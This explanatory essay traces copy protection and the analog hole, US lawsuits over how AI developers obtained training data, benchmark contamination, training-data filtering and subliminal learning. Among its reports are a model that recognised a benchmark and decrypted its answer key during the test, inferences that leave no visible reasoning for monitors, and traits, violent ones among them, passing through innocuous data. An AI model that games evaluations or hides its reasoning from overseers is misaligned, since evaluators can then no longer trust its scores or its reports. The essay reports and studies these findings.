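Owners could not always choose the strictest setting. They could forbid all copying of discs and pay-per-view films, but they had to allow a first copy of ordinary subscription television. For free broadcasts, they could restrict only redistribution.

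The penalties were heavy. A court could award $200 to $2,500 in damages for each device, and someone who deliberately broke the law for profit risked five years in prison for a first offence.

The bill still left large gaps. It exempted professional equipment and let shops go on selling devices made before it took effect. It also defined the covered devices by the analog video signal they receive, so it would not have covered a camera pointed at a television, which receives light.

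Much of the criticism concerned VEIL. Edward Felten, a Princeton computer scientist, asked the company that sold it for the specification, since the bill would have made it part of the law. As he describes in Princeton CITP's *Analog Hole Bill Would Impose a Secret Law*, he could see it only if he paid $10,000 and promised not to discuss it with anyone, and even then he would see only the half that covers detecting the mark. Without the details, outsiders could not judge how much the system would add to the price of a television or how often it would block lawful copying by mistake.

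EFF objected that nobody had independently tested VEIL as copy protection, and that its main use had been in Batman toys. This was a serious objection after the SDMI challenge. EFF overstated the bill, however, when it complained that officials could replace a failed VEIL with anything they liked. The Patent and Trademark Office could order improvements to the detection of VEIL, but only within "the same underlying VEIL technology", so it could not mandate a better technology if VEIL itself was unsound.

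The House referred the bill to its Judiciary Committee, and it died there.

### Why one copy is enough

Even a sound watermark would have faced an objection that four Microsoft engineers had set out three years earlier. Biddle, England and colleagues (2002), in *The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution*, use "darknet" for all the ways people share copies, from lending a cassette to using Napster, an early file-sharing service. They make three assumptions:

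- Some fraction of users will be able to get any widely distributed work in a form they can copy.
- People will copy a work if they can and if it interests them.
- Fast connections link these people to one another.

A popular work will therefore leak however well its owner protects the average copy. A few experts will get past the protection, or somebody will take a copy before the owner applies it. Everyone else can then copy the unprotected version without any skill. Felten, in Freedom to Tinker's *DarkNet* (2002), calls this "break once, infringe anywhere". He adds that independent security experts had agreed on the argument for years.

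A simple calculation shows how much depends on the number of buyers. If each of *n* buyers independently has a probability *p* of extracting a copy and sharing it, the chance that at least one copy escapes is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If one buyer in 100,000 has the skill and inclination to copy and leak a work, the expected number of leaks among a million buyers is about ten, and the chance of no leaks is roughly 1 in 22,000. If stronger copy protection cuts the expected number tenfold, to one, the chance of at least one leak is still 63%.

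Biddle and colleagues acknowledge that the conclusion also depends on how easily copies spread. Even weak protection would be "highly effective" if people could share only within small, isolated groups of friends, because somebody would have to break it again in every group, but sophisticated protection would be useless if copies reached everyone instantly. The researchers expected real networks to fall between these extremes, and thought a searchable index of everyone's files mattered more than the details of the protection.

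They set aside military, industrial and personal secrets, because their owners don't distribute them to thousands or millions of anonymous people. The calculation supports this exception. If 20 employees can read a document and each is as unlikely to leak it as the film buyers were, the chance of a leak is about 1 in 5,000. An employee may have a stronger motive than a film fan, and if the probability is 1 in 100 for each employee, the chance of a leak rises to 18%. That is a serious risk, but the owner can reduce it by vetting people or giving fewer of them access, whereas a studio needs a large audience to stay in business.

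### Filming a television for the Copyright Office

The film industry gave one of the clearest public demonstrations of the analog hole to defend encryption. DVDs use an encryption system called CSS, and DeCSS, a program that decrypts them, had been circulating since 1999. Every three years, the US Copyright Office considers exceptions to the ban on breaking such protection. In 2009 teachers asked for an exception so that they could show film clips in class. The industry replied that the teachers didn't need one because they could film the screen.

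*Rulemaking Hearing Section 1201* (2009), a U.S. Copyright Office transcript, records Dan Seymour of the Motion Picture Association of America demonstrating how to copy a DVD by filming the screen. His team had set up a consumer camcorder costing about $900 in front of a television in a dark room, with the sound coming directly from the DVD player. He also played a clip filmed from a $300 computer monitor, next to a version of the same clip that a professor had made by decrypting the disc.

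Tushnet (2009), in *Copyright Office DMCA Hearings*, thought the two versions looked roughly comparable, but the professor objected that his had lost quality when converted for the web. Tushnet, a law professor, also doubted that many teachers had a large enough room that they could make completely dark. Another witness compared the method to chiselling a quotation into a rock and photographing the rock to get the words into a computer.

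In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, sided with the industry and upheld an order that barred a magazine publisher from posting DeCSS. The publisher had argued that the law eliminated fair use, the right to copy parts of a work for purposes such as criticism. The court replied that fair use had never guaranteed copying "by the optimum method", and that a critic could still point a camcorder at the monitor. The analog hole therefore helped to justify the ban on decryption, because it left a lawful way to quote a film. EFF, which opposed the industry in most of these disputes, also calls the hole the last line of defence for fair use.

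The inferior copy did not satisfy everyone. The Library Copyright Alliance (2009) wrote that screen-recording software degrades the picture, and that the damage is more obvious on a large screen. In *Statement of the Librarian of Congress Relating to Section 1201 Rulemaking*, Billington (2010) agreed that fair use sometimes requires breaking the protection on DVDs. The 2012 rule, reproduced by CCCC, an association of college writing teachers, allowed this when screen capture and other alternatives could not give the quality needed. Those alternatives can be good enough for following a film's story but too poor for studying its lighting.

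### What imperfect protection can do

Fritz Attaway, also of the Motion Picture Association, told the 2009 hearing that CSS had been "extremely effective", even though everyone knew that the tool for breaking it was easy to find. He said most people didn't bother because the tool was inconvenient and the copies were not always very good. Filmmaker Magazine's *Documentarians Go to Washington to Debate the DMCA* reports that industry lawyers said the law was meant to create inconvenience. DVDs sold extremely well even though CSS had been broken, so the protection may not have needed to be strong. But the sales don't show that it helped, since people also buy films because buying is easy.

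Biddle and colleagues warn that stronger protection can reduce sales. A song that plays on only three computers is worth less to an honest buyer than a free copy that plays anywhere. They advise sellers to compete on price and convenience.

Delaying copies can help when a work loses value quickly. Satellite broadcasters change their keys every few seconds, so a stolen key is of little use unless it is shared almost immediately. A viewer who gets a football match the next day has missed most of what subscribers paid for. Delay does less to protect a classic film, which keeps its value for much longer.

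Copyright owners can also use the law against the few people and companies that copying depends on. They were able to shut down the early websites that offered music files, and then Napster, because each relied on central computers with an identifiable operator. Later networks had no centre in principle, but a small fraction of users supplied most of the files, and those users were not anonymous. Encryption gives owners more legal leverage because manufacturers need a licence to build a compatible player, and the licence can require the player to restrict copying.

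Watermarks can also help trace leaks. The seller gives each buyer a slightly different copy, so that a copy found online can be traced to its source. In early 2004, such marks on films sent to Academy Awards voters led to the actor Carmine Caridi, who had been passing his copies to a friend. The Academy expelled him. Record companies have marked advance copies for reviewers in the same way.

Tracing avoids the weakness that the SDMI challenge exposed. If every player must recognise a mark, every player needs a detector, and anyone can use that detector to test whether they have removed the mark. Only the publisher needs to be able to read a tracing mark, so a leaker can never be sure that it is gone. But people can damage the mark by combining several buyers' copies, detection sometimes identifies the wrong person, and preparing a separate copy for every buyer costs money.

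Some of these marks survive filming. The studios' joint specification for digital cinemas requires projection equipment to add an invisible mark that investigators can recover from a camcorder recording. Each five minutes of film carries 35 bits. Sixteen of them give the time to the nearest quarter of an hour, which is enough because a leap year has

366 × 24 × 4 = 35,136 quarter-hours, and 2¹⁶ = 65,536.

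The other 19 bits can distinguish about 524,000 pieces of equipment. The rate is only about one bit every nine seconds, close to the Orange Book's lowest threshold. That is still enough to identify the cinema and the showing, but not the person who held the camera.

### Which AI data is like a film?

The comparison with AI is closest for published text. Thousands of people can already read a newspaper's archive, and a developer needs only one usable copy to train a model on it. Filming a screen loses some of the picture, but retyping an article preserves every word, so in this respect a newspaper's work is harder to protect than a studio's. A chatbot's answers can be copied in the same way, because customers have to be able to read them.

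The comparison with copy protection fails for data that can be used without showing it to outsiders. Customers can use a model without ever receiving its weights, so the darknet argument applies to the weights only if the developer publishes them. A hospital can let a program count the patients who have a certain illness and release only the total. A film studio can't withhold its work this way, because its customers pay to see the film itself.

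Patient letters also fall under the exception for secrets that few people hold. That lowers the chance of a leak, but it can make each leak more serious. A pirated film costs the studio little until copies spread, whereas a diagnosis may do all its harm when it reaches one employer, so the darknet argument's assumption about fast connections is irrelevant here.

Tracing works less well for such secrets than for films. A mark in a picture can survive filming because the camera preserves most of the picture. If someone reads a letter and describes it in different words, only the meaning is preserved, so a mark in the layout or wording is lost. To find out which employee talked, the hospital would have to start with its record of who opened the letter.

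## Do limits on training data survive a change of form?

Most limits on training data apply to one version of the material, such as a page at a certain address, a file, a printed copy or an exact run of words, so developers can train on another version. If a lecturer tells crawlers to avoid the web page that holds a lecture, a model can still learn what the lecturer said from a transcript or translation at another address.

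Copyright is different because it covers copies of a work in any form. But owners enforce it through lawsuits, usually long after the training, and several of the suits over AI have depended less on the form of the copy than on how the developer got it.

### Speech into text

Metz, Kang, Frenkel and colleagues reported in the New York Times in April 2024 that OpenAI had run short of good English text in late 2021. Its researchers built Whisper, a speech-to-text program, and a team used it to transcribe more than a million hours of YouTube video. OpenAI used the transcripts to train GPT-4. Fortune (2024) called the report a bombshell because YouTube's terms of service forbid this kind of collection.

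YouTube limits access through its terms, which bind people who use the site, and through a technical measure that makes video files hard to download. That measure doesn't protect a transcript, which is plain text and often has no sign of where it came from. A filter that removed everything from YouTube's web address would miss a transcript stored anywhere else.

The transcript is also far smaller than the video. At 150 words a minute, a million hours of speech comes to 9 billion words, or roughly 54 gigabytes of text. If each hour of video takes one gigabyte, the text is nearly 20,000 times smaller. It loses the pictures, the music and the tone of voice, but a model that handles only text could not have used those.

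Google was best placed to enforce the rule, but according to the newspaper, some of its employees knew what OpenAI was doing and didn't intervene, because Google had also trained models on transcripts of YouTube videos.

### Paper into text

Print physically limits a book's use as training data, because a model can't be trained on paper. Anthropic bought millions of printed books, many second-hand, cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and threw the paper away. It had also downloaded more than seven million books from pirate libraries. Three authors sued, and in June 2025 federal judge William Alsup treated the two collections differently in *Bartz v. Anthropic*.

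Alsup held that training on the books was fair use. He held that scanning the printed copies was also fair use, because Anthropic had bought each one and replaced it with a single digital copy that it did not share outside the company. But he ruled that Anthropic had no right to build a permanent library out of pirated copies, even if it later used some of them lawfully. Anthropic settled that part of the case for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of nearly half a million books.

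The authors did not allege that Anthropic's models had given users infringing copies of their books, so the ruling does not settle cases in which a model does. It also came from one trial judge, and other judges may weigh fair use differently.

A scanned book and a pirated one can contain exactly the same words, so a filter can't use the text alone to separate lawful copies from unlawful ones. The developer needs a record of where each file came from, and that record has to stay with the text through cleaning, splitting and mixing with other data.

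### Rephrased test questions

Developers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. They have their own reason to keep benchmarks out of the training data, because a model that has already seen the answers gets an inflated score. The usual filter searches the training data for runs of words that also appear in the benchmark. The developers of GPT-3, for example, looked for shared runs of 13 words.

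Suppose a test includes the question, "A train leaves at nine and covers 120 miles at 40 miles an hour. When does it arrive?" A web page might contain the same problem, worded as "What time is it when a train that set off at nine has gone 120 miles, at a steady 40 miles an hour?" The longest run of words they share is four, so the filter keeps the page. A model trained on that page has still been trained on the problem, and possibly on its answer, noon.

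In *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023) had a language model reword benchmark questions, checked that overlap filters no longer caught them, and trained small models on the reworded questions. Meta's Llama 2, with 13 billion weights, rose from 54.8% to 85.9% on MMLU, a broad test of school and professional knowledge. GPT-4, then the leading model and thought to be far larger, scored 86.4%. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, a related model of the same size rose from 36.0% to 81.1%, above GPT-4's reported 67.0%. Translating the questions also got them past the filters.

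These models are now long out of date, and the researchers contaminated them on purpose, so the scores show how large the effect can be rather than how large it usually is. To look for accidental contamination, the same team used one model to find similar passages in two large public training sets and another to judge whether they were the same problem. They found matches for 8–18% of HumanEval. Some of these are probably coincidences, because HumanEval problems are short exercises and two teachers can easily set the same one.

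*Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) found the same problem in newer data, the published training data of the model Olmo 3. It reports near-equivalents of 78% of the problems in a test drawn from the programming site Codeforces, and exact copies of half the puzzles in ZebraLogic, a test of logical deduction. Training on near-equivalents raised scores, including on held-back questions from the same benchmark.

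That last finding makes contamination harder to define, because a model that improves on questions it has never seen has learned something, though perhaps only how to handle one style of test.

*The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye, 2025) measures how much altered copies of a passage help a model memorise the original. A near-duplicate can contribute up to 0.8 times as much as an exact copy, but the effect depends mainly on shared wording and much less on shared meaning. A thorough paraphrase may therefore keep a model from reciting a passage while still teaching it what the passage says. That would help a novelist worried about verbatim copying, but not a test writer who needs to keep the answers secret.

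### Markers that get left behind

Benchmark authors also ask developers directly to leave their material out by adding a canary string, a marker text that means "do not train on this". BIG-bench, a large collection of tests published in 2022, has files that contain a sentence asking that the data never appear in training sets, followed by a long identifier that should occur nowhere else. A developer can search for the identifier and drop every document that contains it. An outsider can check whether a finished model can complete the identifier, which would suggest that the identifier was in its training data.

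The marker protects only the copies that contain it. If a researcher quotes three test questions in a paper, the questions appear there without the marker. The same goes for a blog post, a translation or a screenshot. The marker can be lost without any intent to hide the source, since a sensible editor would cut a long string of random characters. Even an intact marker is only a request to keep the text out of training data. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 (2023) says that parts of BIG-bench got into the training data by mistake, and leaves the benchmark out of the results.

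A more recent case involves BrowseComp, OpenAI's set of 1,266 questions whose answers take a long web search to find. *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance*, published by Anthropic in 2026, describes how the company's own model performed on the test. According to Pkm-wiki's summary, the model got the answers to 11 problems from the benchmark's own materials. Most of these leaks came from ordinary papers and blog posts discussing the questions. In two runs, however, the model inferred that it was probably being tested, identified the benchmark, and recovered the official answers. OpenAI had encrypted the answers, but the key was also public, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 saw through an AI test, cracked the encryption*.

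The model found these answers while taking the test, so the case does not show that it had trained on them. But the same papers and blog posts are available to any crawler that collects training data.

Anthropic blocked the leaked sources and reran the 11 problems, and the model still got eight right. Its overall score fell only from 86.81% to 86.57%, roughly the effect of losing three problems out of 1,266.

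Anthropic also noticed a leak that might belong on Lampson's list. Some online shops automatically create a permanent page for whatever a visitor searches for, even when they sell nothing of the kind. When an agent types its best guess about a BrowseComp question into such a shop's search box, both the search and the new page are allowed, but the guess is now on the public web, where later agents can read it.

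Section 1202 of the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act bars people from deliberately removing a work's title, author's name or licence terms if they know, or should know, that this will help someone infringe copyright. In *Beyond Infringement*, Bersh (2026) argues that training can't comply with a broad reading of this rule, because it necessarily separates such details from the text. Bersh would limit claims to outputs that exactly match the training data. In September 2026 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, rejected an expansive use of the section. Mullin (2026) welcomed the decision on behalf of EFF in *Victory! Appeals Court Rejects Expansive New Copyright Claim*. If courts insist on exact copies, the rule will help copyright holders least when a model has changed the wording.

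### Locks and requests

Section 1201 of the same act protects the barrier around a work. The federal judge Hellerstein (2026), in *Order and Opinion Denying Defendants' Motion to Dismiss*, sets out the distinction on which most of the AI cases depend. An access control stops people from getting at a work without permission. A copy control lets them see or hear the work but stops them from copying it. The act treats the two differently:

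| | Access control | Copy control |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking it | Banned | Not banned |
| Supplying tools made to break it | Banned | Banned |

Getting past a copy control is not a separate offence, which matters because people sometimes have a right to copy, as with fair use. The copying itself may still infringe copyright.

The act defines access control more narrowly than is usual in computer security. An access control must ordinarily require "the application of information, or a process or a treatment", with the owner's authority, before anyone can reach the work. Circumventing it means unscrambling or decrypting the work, or avoiding, bypassing, removing, deactivating or impairing the control.

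Publishers can use robots.txt files to ask crawlers to stay away, but a crawler needs no password or key to get past them. Ziff Davis, the publisher of CNET and PCMag, complained that OpenAI had collected its articles even though it had used these files to tell OpenAI's crawler to stay away. In *Opinion & Order*, the judge, Stein (2025), compared the files to a "keep off the grass" sign, which does not control access to a lawn. Stein added that ignoring a request is not circumvention either, because OpenAI had not disabled or broken anything.

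Ziff Davis tried again with the more serious allegation that OpenAI had encouraged websites to use the files, found that obeying them got in the way of its work, and reconfigured its crawler to ignore them. Three days after the first ruling, Stein held that this would make no difference even if true, because the files block a crawler only if its maker chooses to obey them. In the first ruling, Stein had distinguished an older case in which the Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages, had refused to show users pages because of such a file, so the block didn't depend on the visitor's cooperation.

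Each YouTube video has a page that anyone can open and a separate address for the file that the page plays. Record companies say that YouTube scrambles the file's address with a "rolling cipher", which changes from time to time, so that outsiders can't simply download the file. They accuse Udio and Suno, two AI music companies, of using software to get around the cipher and collect songs for training.

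The Udio case began as *UMG v. Uncharted Labs*, after Udio's legal name. Udio argued that the cipher is a copy control, which it would be free to circumvent. In April 2026 Hellerstein let the claim go ahead but did not decide whether the cipher is a copy control. A judge at that stage has to assume the complaint is true, and Hellerstein wrote that classifying the cipher would take more evidence about how it works.

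In August another federal judge allowed the same claim against Suno and gave fuller reasons, in *Memorandum and Order on Plaintiffs' First Motion to Amend the Complaint* (Saylor, 2026). Suno's best argument is that anyone can listen to the songs for free, so nothing controls access to them. Saylor answered by citing cases on DVDs. A disc's owner may watch it on a licensed player, but courts have held that decrypting it with other software is circumvention. By Suno's reasoning, he wrote, a disc's encryption would stop being an access control if the studios gave away a player with every disc.

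Saylor accepted a limit to this, from a line of cases which hold that a lock doesn't count if the owner has left another way in wide open. In the first case, a printer maker claimed that a check on its toner cartridges protected the printer's software, but anyone who bought the printer could read the software straight from its memory. Saylor saw no sign so far of a similar way around YouTube's player.

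As the record companies describe it, the cipher restricts which program may fetch the file, not which people. In security terms that is still an access control, since such rules can apply to programs as well as people, so Saylor's reading seems better. The practical argument for Suno's reading is that if every website that hides a file's address has an access control, ordinary ways of saving a freely available video may become unlawful even when the copy itself would be fair use.

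In the autumn of 2026, other judges also let such claims proceed in suits by YouTube creators against ByteDance (MediaPost, *ByteDance Must Face Suit Over Scraping*, 2026) and Apple (MediaPost, *Apple Must Face Suit Over YouTube Scraping*, 2026). ChatGPT Is Eating the World, a blog that tracks these cases, suggests there are so many partly because a creator can bring a section 1201 claim without first registering a copyright. None of these rulings settles what the cipher is. An appeals court in New York has had that question before it since 2023, in a case brought by a site that downloads YouTube videos for its users, but it had not ruled when Hellerstein wrote.

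Reddit licenses its users' posts to Google, and it accuses SerpApi of collecting them from Google's results pages for customers such as Perplexity, an AI search company. Reddit's access controls on its own site would not have prevented this, because SerpApi took the posts from Google's copy. Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit v. SerpApi LLC* (2026) reports that a court let the access-control claims proceed against both SerpApi and Perplexity. But according to Techdirt, a judge had dismissed Google's own suit against SerpApi about a month earlier, with permission to refile.

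### Recording a lawful playback

Someone who plays a song on YouTube and records the sound has probably not circumvented anything. Saylor wrote that using the authorised process is not circumvention, even without permission. One case he relied on involved a company that had logged in to a competitor's website with somebody else's password. The court held that the company had gone through the barrier instead of breaking it. Recording from YouTube's own player also leaves the cipher intact. In the DeCSS case, the appeals court similarly remarked that a critic could point a camcorder at the monitor.

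The law is less settled for recording software than for cameras. The Copyright Office has granted exceptions for some screen-recording programs in case using them counts as circumvention. In *Cordova v. Huneault*, a dispute between YouTube creators, the defence said that screen recording could explain the copied footage. Slashdot's *Court Rules That Ripping YouTube Clips Can Violate the DMCA* (2026) reports that the judge let the claim proceed anyway. The ruling doesn't establish that screen recording is circumvention, because the plaintiff had alleged that the defendants used downloading software. Whether they did must still be decided on the evidence.

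In the creators' lawsuit against OpenAI, Ted Entertainment's *Plaintiffs' Opposition to Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2026) argues that permission to stream a video is not permission to obtain the file. But a developer that records the playback makes a new file and never obtains YouTube's. Few recording devices have to block this, because Congress never passed the bill to close the analog hole.

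The cipher makes the developer's collection of video slower and more visible, but not impossible. Playing a million hours of video at normal speed would take one player 114 years. A thousand players running day and night would need about six weeks. A large company could afford that, although YouTube might notice the players and block the accounts.

The developer would still have copied the videos and would have to defend those copies as fair use. *Bartz* suggests that a court would ask how the developer got them.

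## Does leaving data out of training keep a model from learning it?

Rephrased test questions and unmarked transcripts get into training data because filters don't detect them. Even if a filter caught every copy, a model could still infer the removed material from the remaining data. That risk seems low when developers remove a whole subject and higher when they remove a single fact.

### Removing a whole subject

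In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tried to keep models from learning biology that might help someone build a weapon. They measured success with exam questions about harmless facts from related research, assuming that a model that didn't know those facts was unlikely to know the dangerous ones.

The filter used a list of technical terms that a language model had extracted from 24,453 documents on the subject. The strong version dropped every document that contained two or more of the terms, which removed 8.42% of the pre-training documents. In the last stage of training, a milder version used a second program to keep flagged documents that were harmless. The team preferred to remove too much rather than too little. Filtering added less than 1% to the computing needed for training.

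The researchers then trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens, some with the filter and some without. A model could score 46% on the original four-option exam by always picking the longest answer, so the team discarded questions that models could guess from the options alone and added a test in which the model never saw the options side by side. On that test the filtered models did no better than chance, and filtering did not reduce their general knowledge.

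Filtering matters most when a developer publishes the weights, because anyone can then train the model further. Most earlier safeguards train a finished model to suppress what it has learned, and a few hundred more training steps can usually undo them. The filtered models resisted 10,000 steps of training on about 300 million tokens of text about the missing subject. Even training on ordinary Wikipedia articles undid one kind of suppression, but it taught the filtered models nothing about the subject. These tests used less than a thousandth as much data as the original training, so someone with far more text and computing power might still teach the models the subject.

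However, the filtered models could use the missing material when it appeared in the prompt. The team wrote 1,000 questions and supplied each with a scientific abstract that contained the answer. Both the filtered and unfiltered models did well. An agent that can search the web could therefore look up what its developer left out. O'Brien and colleagues point out that the person using the agent could run the same search, in which case the agent may add little.

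They also suggest that a company with private weights could use this by storing the removed material in a database and letting the model consult it only for trusted users. The knowledge would then be back in files, where a reference monitor can check each request.

Dropping whole documents wastes useful text, since a history of a city may contain just one paragraph about an epidemic. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens instead, using medicine as a safe test subject. Their largest filtered model, with 1.8 billion weights, predicted medical text no better than an unfiltered model trained with a seven-thousandth of the computing power. With whole-document filtering, the equivalent fraction was only about a thirtieth. On medical exam questions the filtered models scored around chance, with no noticeable loss in other subjects.

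Filtering also became more effective as the models grew, although all of them were tiny by commercial standards. Rathi and Radford caution that GPT-2, an early language model trained on English documents, picked up basic French from stray French phrases in them. A more capable model may need even less leftover text.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that filtering seems to work better against broad domains of knowledge than against narrower behaviours. One likely reason is that a filter can search for a subject's vocabulary, but a habit such as flattering the user can appear in text about anything.

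### Working out a missing fact

A single fact is harder to remove than a subject, because other documents may imply it. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model could combine such hints. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5, then a widely used OpenAI model, on records that gave the distance from a place identified only by a code number to a known city. One record might state that "City 50337" is 16,900 kilometres from Sydney.

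That record narrows the unknown city's location to a circle around Sydney. A second distance, from another city, usually narrows it to the two points where the circles cross, and a third identifies the right one. No record names the unknown city, so a filter that checks records one at a time has nothing to remove.

The researchers used five places, one of which was Paris, labelled City 50337, with about 5,000 records for each. They left out known cities within 2,000 kilometres, which would have made the task too easy, and added small errors to the distances. When asked afterwards what each place was, the models named the right city 56% of the time on average. When asked to pick a typical food from a list of dishes from neighbouring countries, the models gave the right one a probability of 57%. They answered without writing out any reasoning, so someone monitoring their written reasoning would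 have seen nothing.

The models seem to have combined the hints during training. GPT-3.5 essentially failed to identify the cities when the researchers instead put up to 200 records in the prompt and asked for an immediate answer.

The models did poorly on harder puzzles. In one, each training example came from one of two arithmetic rules, with no name to show which, and the models were only somewhat better than chance at identifying the pair of rules. They also struggled with more complicated formulas. Treutlein and colleagues thought that models of the time were unlikely to manage the much more complex inferences that would matter for safety. But GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on every task where they compared the two, and both models are now long out of date, so their doubt is weak evidence about current models.

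*Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 finding by Wang and colleagues that fine-tuning on several tasks of this kind has much the same effect as adding one fixed list of numbers to the model's internal activity. This suggests that the model makes one compact change that fits all the records, instead of memorising them separately.

Because models can infer facts from hints, removing a fact from the training data may not keep a model from learning it, especially if the fact is narrow. O'Brien and colleagues' filter removed a whole subject and probably most of the hints about it, which may be why their models didn't learn it. A developer who wanted to hide only the identity of City 50337 would have to remove thousands of harmless distances. Differential privacy would offer little protection either, because it limits the influence of any single record,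 and here thousands of records provide evidence for the same fact.

### A taste for owls

A model's habits can spread through data that doesn't hint at them. Alex Cloud of Anthropic, Owain Evans of the research group Truthful AI, and their colleagues demonstrated this in a 2025 preprint, which *Nature* published in 2026 as *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*. They called the effect subliminal learning.

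*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) repeats the procedure, which starts with two copies of one model. The researchers tell the first copy, the teacher, that it loves a certain animal, and ask it to continue lists of random numbers. They discard any answer containing anything but numbers and separators. They then fine-tune the second copy, the student, on the remaining lists and ask it for its favourite animal. In Cloud and colleagues' best-known example, a student from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family chose the owl about 12% of the time before this training and about 60% afterwards.

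Models have also picked up violent tendencies from training data that contained no reference to violence, according to Hughes's news report *The best solution is to murder him in his sleep*, whose headline quotes a model's answer.

*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) reports that shuffling the numbers destroys the signal, so their order matters as well as which ones the teacher tends to produce. The preference for owls did not pass from a GPT-4.1 teacher to a student from Qwen, a different family of models. If the lists contained a message that any model could decode, the Qwen student should have been able to learn it too.

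Much smaller networks show the same dependence on shared starting weights. In one experiment, a teacher network learns to read handwritten digits but has a few spare outputs that play no part in reading them. A student network learns to copy only those spare outputs. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) reports that a student with the same random starting weights as its teacher then read 75.16% of digits correctly. A student with different starting weights read 9.52% correctly, close to the roughly 10% expected from guessing.

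### Why imitation carries the trait along

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that explains why the shared start matters. The core of the proof is short when the student learns by reducing its squared error.

Let *θ* be the weights that the teacher and student share at the start, and let *f*(*θ*) be the list of the model's outputs on the training inputs, whatever those inputs are. Let *J* be the matrix of output derivatives, in which each entry gives the rate at which one output changes as one weight changes. If the teacher's weights move by a small step *d*, its outputs become approximately

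*f*(*θ* + *d*) ≈ *f*(*θ*) + *Jd*.

The student is still at *θ*, so the gap between its outputs and the teacher's is *Jd*. Its error is

*E* = ½ |*f*(student) − *f*(teacher)|².

Gradient descent, the standard training method, moves the student's weights in the direction in which this error falls fastest. That direction is

*J*′*Jd*,

where *J*′ is *J* with its rows and columns swapped. The overlap between this direction and the teacher's step is their dot product:

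*d* · *J*′*Jd* = (*Jd*) · (*Jd*) = |*Jd*|².

A squared length is never negative, so the student's first step never points away from the teacher's. If the teacher's step was a small step of gradient descent towards some goal, such as naming owls more often, then a small enough step by the student moves it towards the same goal or, at worst, makes no difference.

A model with only two weights, *a* and *b*, shows how this works. Both weights start at 0. The model's output on number lists is *a* + *b*, and its preference for owls is *a*. Raising the teacher's *a* to 0.1 gives it a preference for owls and also raises its number output to 0.1. The student is trained only on that number output. Since *a* and *b* affect the output equally, gradient descent raises both equally, and the student's number output matches the teacher's when each weight reaches 0.05. The student then has half the teacher's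 preference for owls, though nothing in its training involved owls.

A student with a different start might have *b* − *a* as its number output. To reach 0.1, gradient descent raises *b* to 0.05 and lowers *a* to −0.05. This student matches the numbers equally well, but its preference for owls falls.

The theorem guarantees very little about how much the student learns from the teacher. If the number output depended on *b* alone, *Jd* would be zero and the student would learn nothing about owls. Zhang and Chen (2026) found cases close to this in *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, which compares quantum networks with ordinary ones. They trained teacher networks to confuse pictures of trousers and sandals, then trained students to copy only the teachers' outputs on handwritten digits. A very small ordinary network picked up about 40% of its teacher's confusion, while two networks of a type designed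 for images picked up essentially none.

Zhang and Chen also stress that the proof covers only the student's first step, near the shared start. Later steps begin from different weights, which change *J*. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) followed digit-reading students throughout training. About 78% of the steps pointed at least slightly towards better digit reading, but the average alignment was only 0.0075, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. These small effects added up to an average accuracy of 55%, with individual students ranging from 26% to 76%.

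The theorem also doesn't directly cover the owl experiment, because it concerns a teacher whose weights have moved, and the owl-loving teacher had the original weights and an extra instruction. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) help to connect the two in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. They found that the instruction works largely like a steering vector, a fixed list of numbers added to the model's internal activity, and that training installs a similar vector in the student. When they reversed the student's change along its vector, more than half of the trait-related behaviour disappeared. One model's steering vector did not reliably help to predict the number lists another model generated, which fits the finding that traits failed to pass between model families.

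### Is it an artifact of cheap training?

Nief and colleagues argued in June 2026 that subliminal learning is a by-product of low-rank adaptation (LoRA). LoRA reduces the resources that fine-tuning needs by freezing the original weights and training a small addition to them. Full fine-tuning of a table with 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns adjusts 16 million weights. LoRA instead trains two smaller tables, one with 4,000 rows and *r* columns and the other with *r* rows and 4,000 columns, and adds their product to the original. At a rank of *r* = 8, it adjusts only 64,000 numbers.

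Nief and colleagues trained open models on 10,000 number lists at a range of ranks. As rank increased, the effect generally grew and then shrank. A love of cats transferred most strongly at rank 8, and a love of eagles, owls or wolves at rank 64, while a love of dolphins didn't transfer at all. The effect disappeared under full fine-tuning.

Subliminal learning also depended on the system prompt, the instructions given before a conversation. In one test, researchers trained student models under a prompt that called them ChatGPT. The students named the wolf in 98% of their answers when tested with the same prompt, but in less than 1% when the prompt called them Qwen instead. The researchers concluded that subliminal learning is too fragile to be a dependable channel.

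Their argument explains why the effect had appeared so inconsistently in open models. Cloud and colleagues used rank 8 for their open models and found the effect for only four animals. Nief and colleagues found it for several more by raising the rank. Blank and colleagues also saw no transfer in three open models under full fine-tuning.

The LoRA argument doesn't explain the strongest and most consistent of the original results, which came through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. OpenAI does not disclose whether the service uses LoRA, which would fit the argument, or adjusts all the weights, which would contradict it. The digit-reading networks are a further difficulty because they show the effect without LoRA.

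In November, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) replied directly in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*. When they tuned the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, separately for each rank, the rise and fall vanished and the effect was strongest at the lowest ranks. With 25,800 number lists from a cat-loving teacher, rank-1 students named the cat as their favourite animal 87% of the time, compared with 3% for fully fine-tuned students. This matches Nief and colleagues' result for full fine-tuning. But with 500,000 lists, students picked up the trait strongly at every rank tested and under full fine-tuning.

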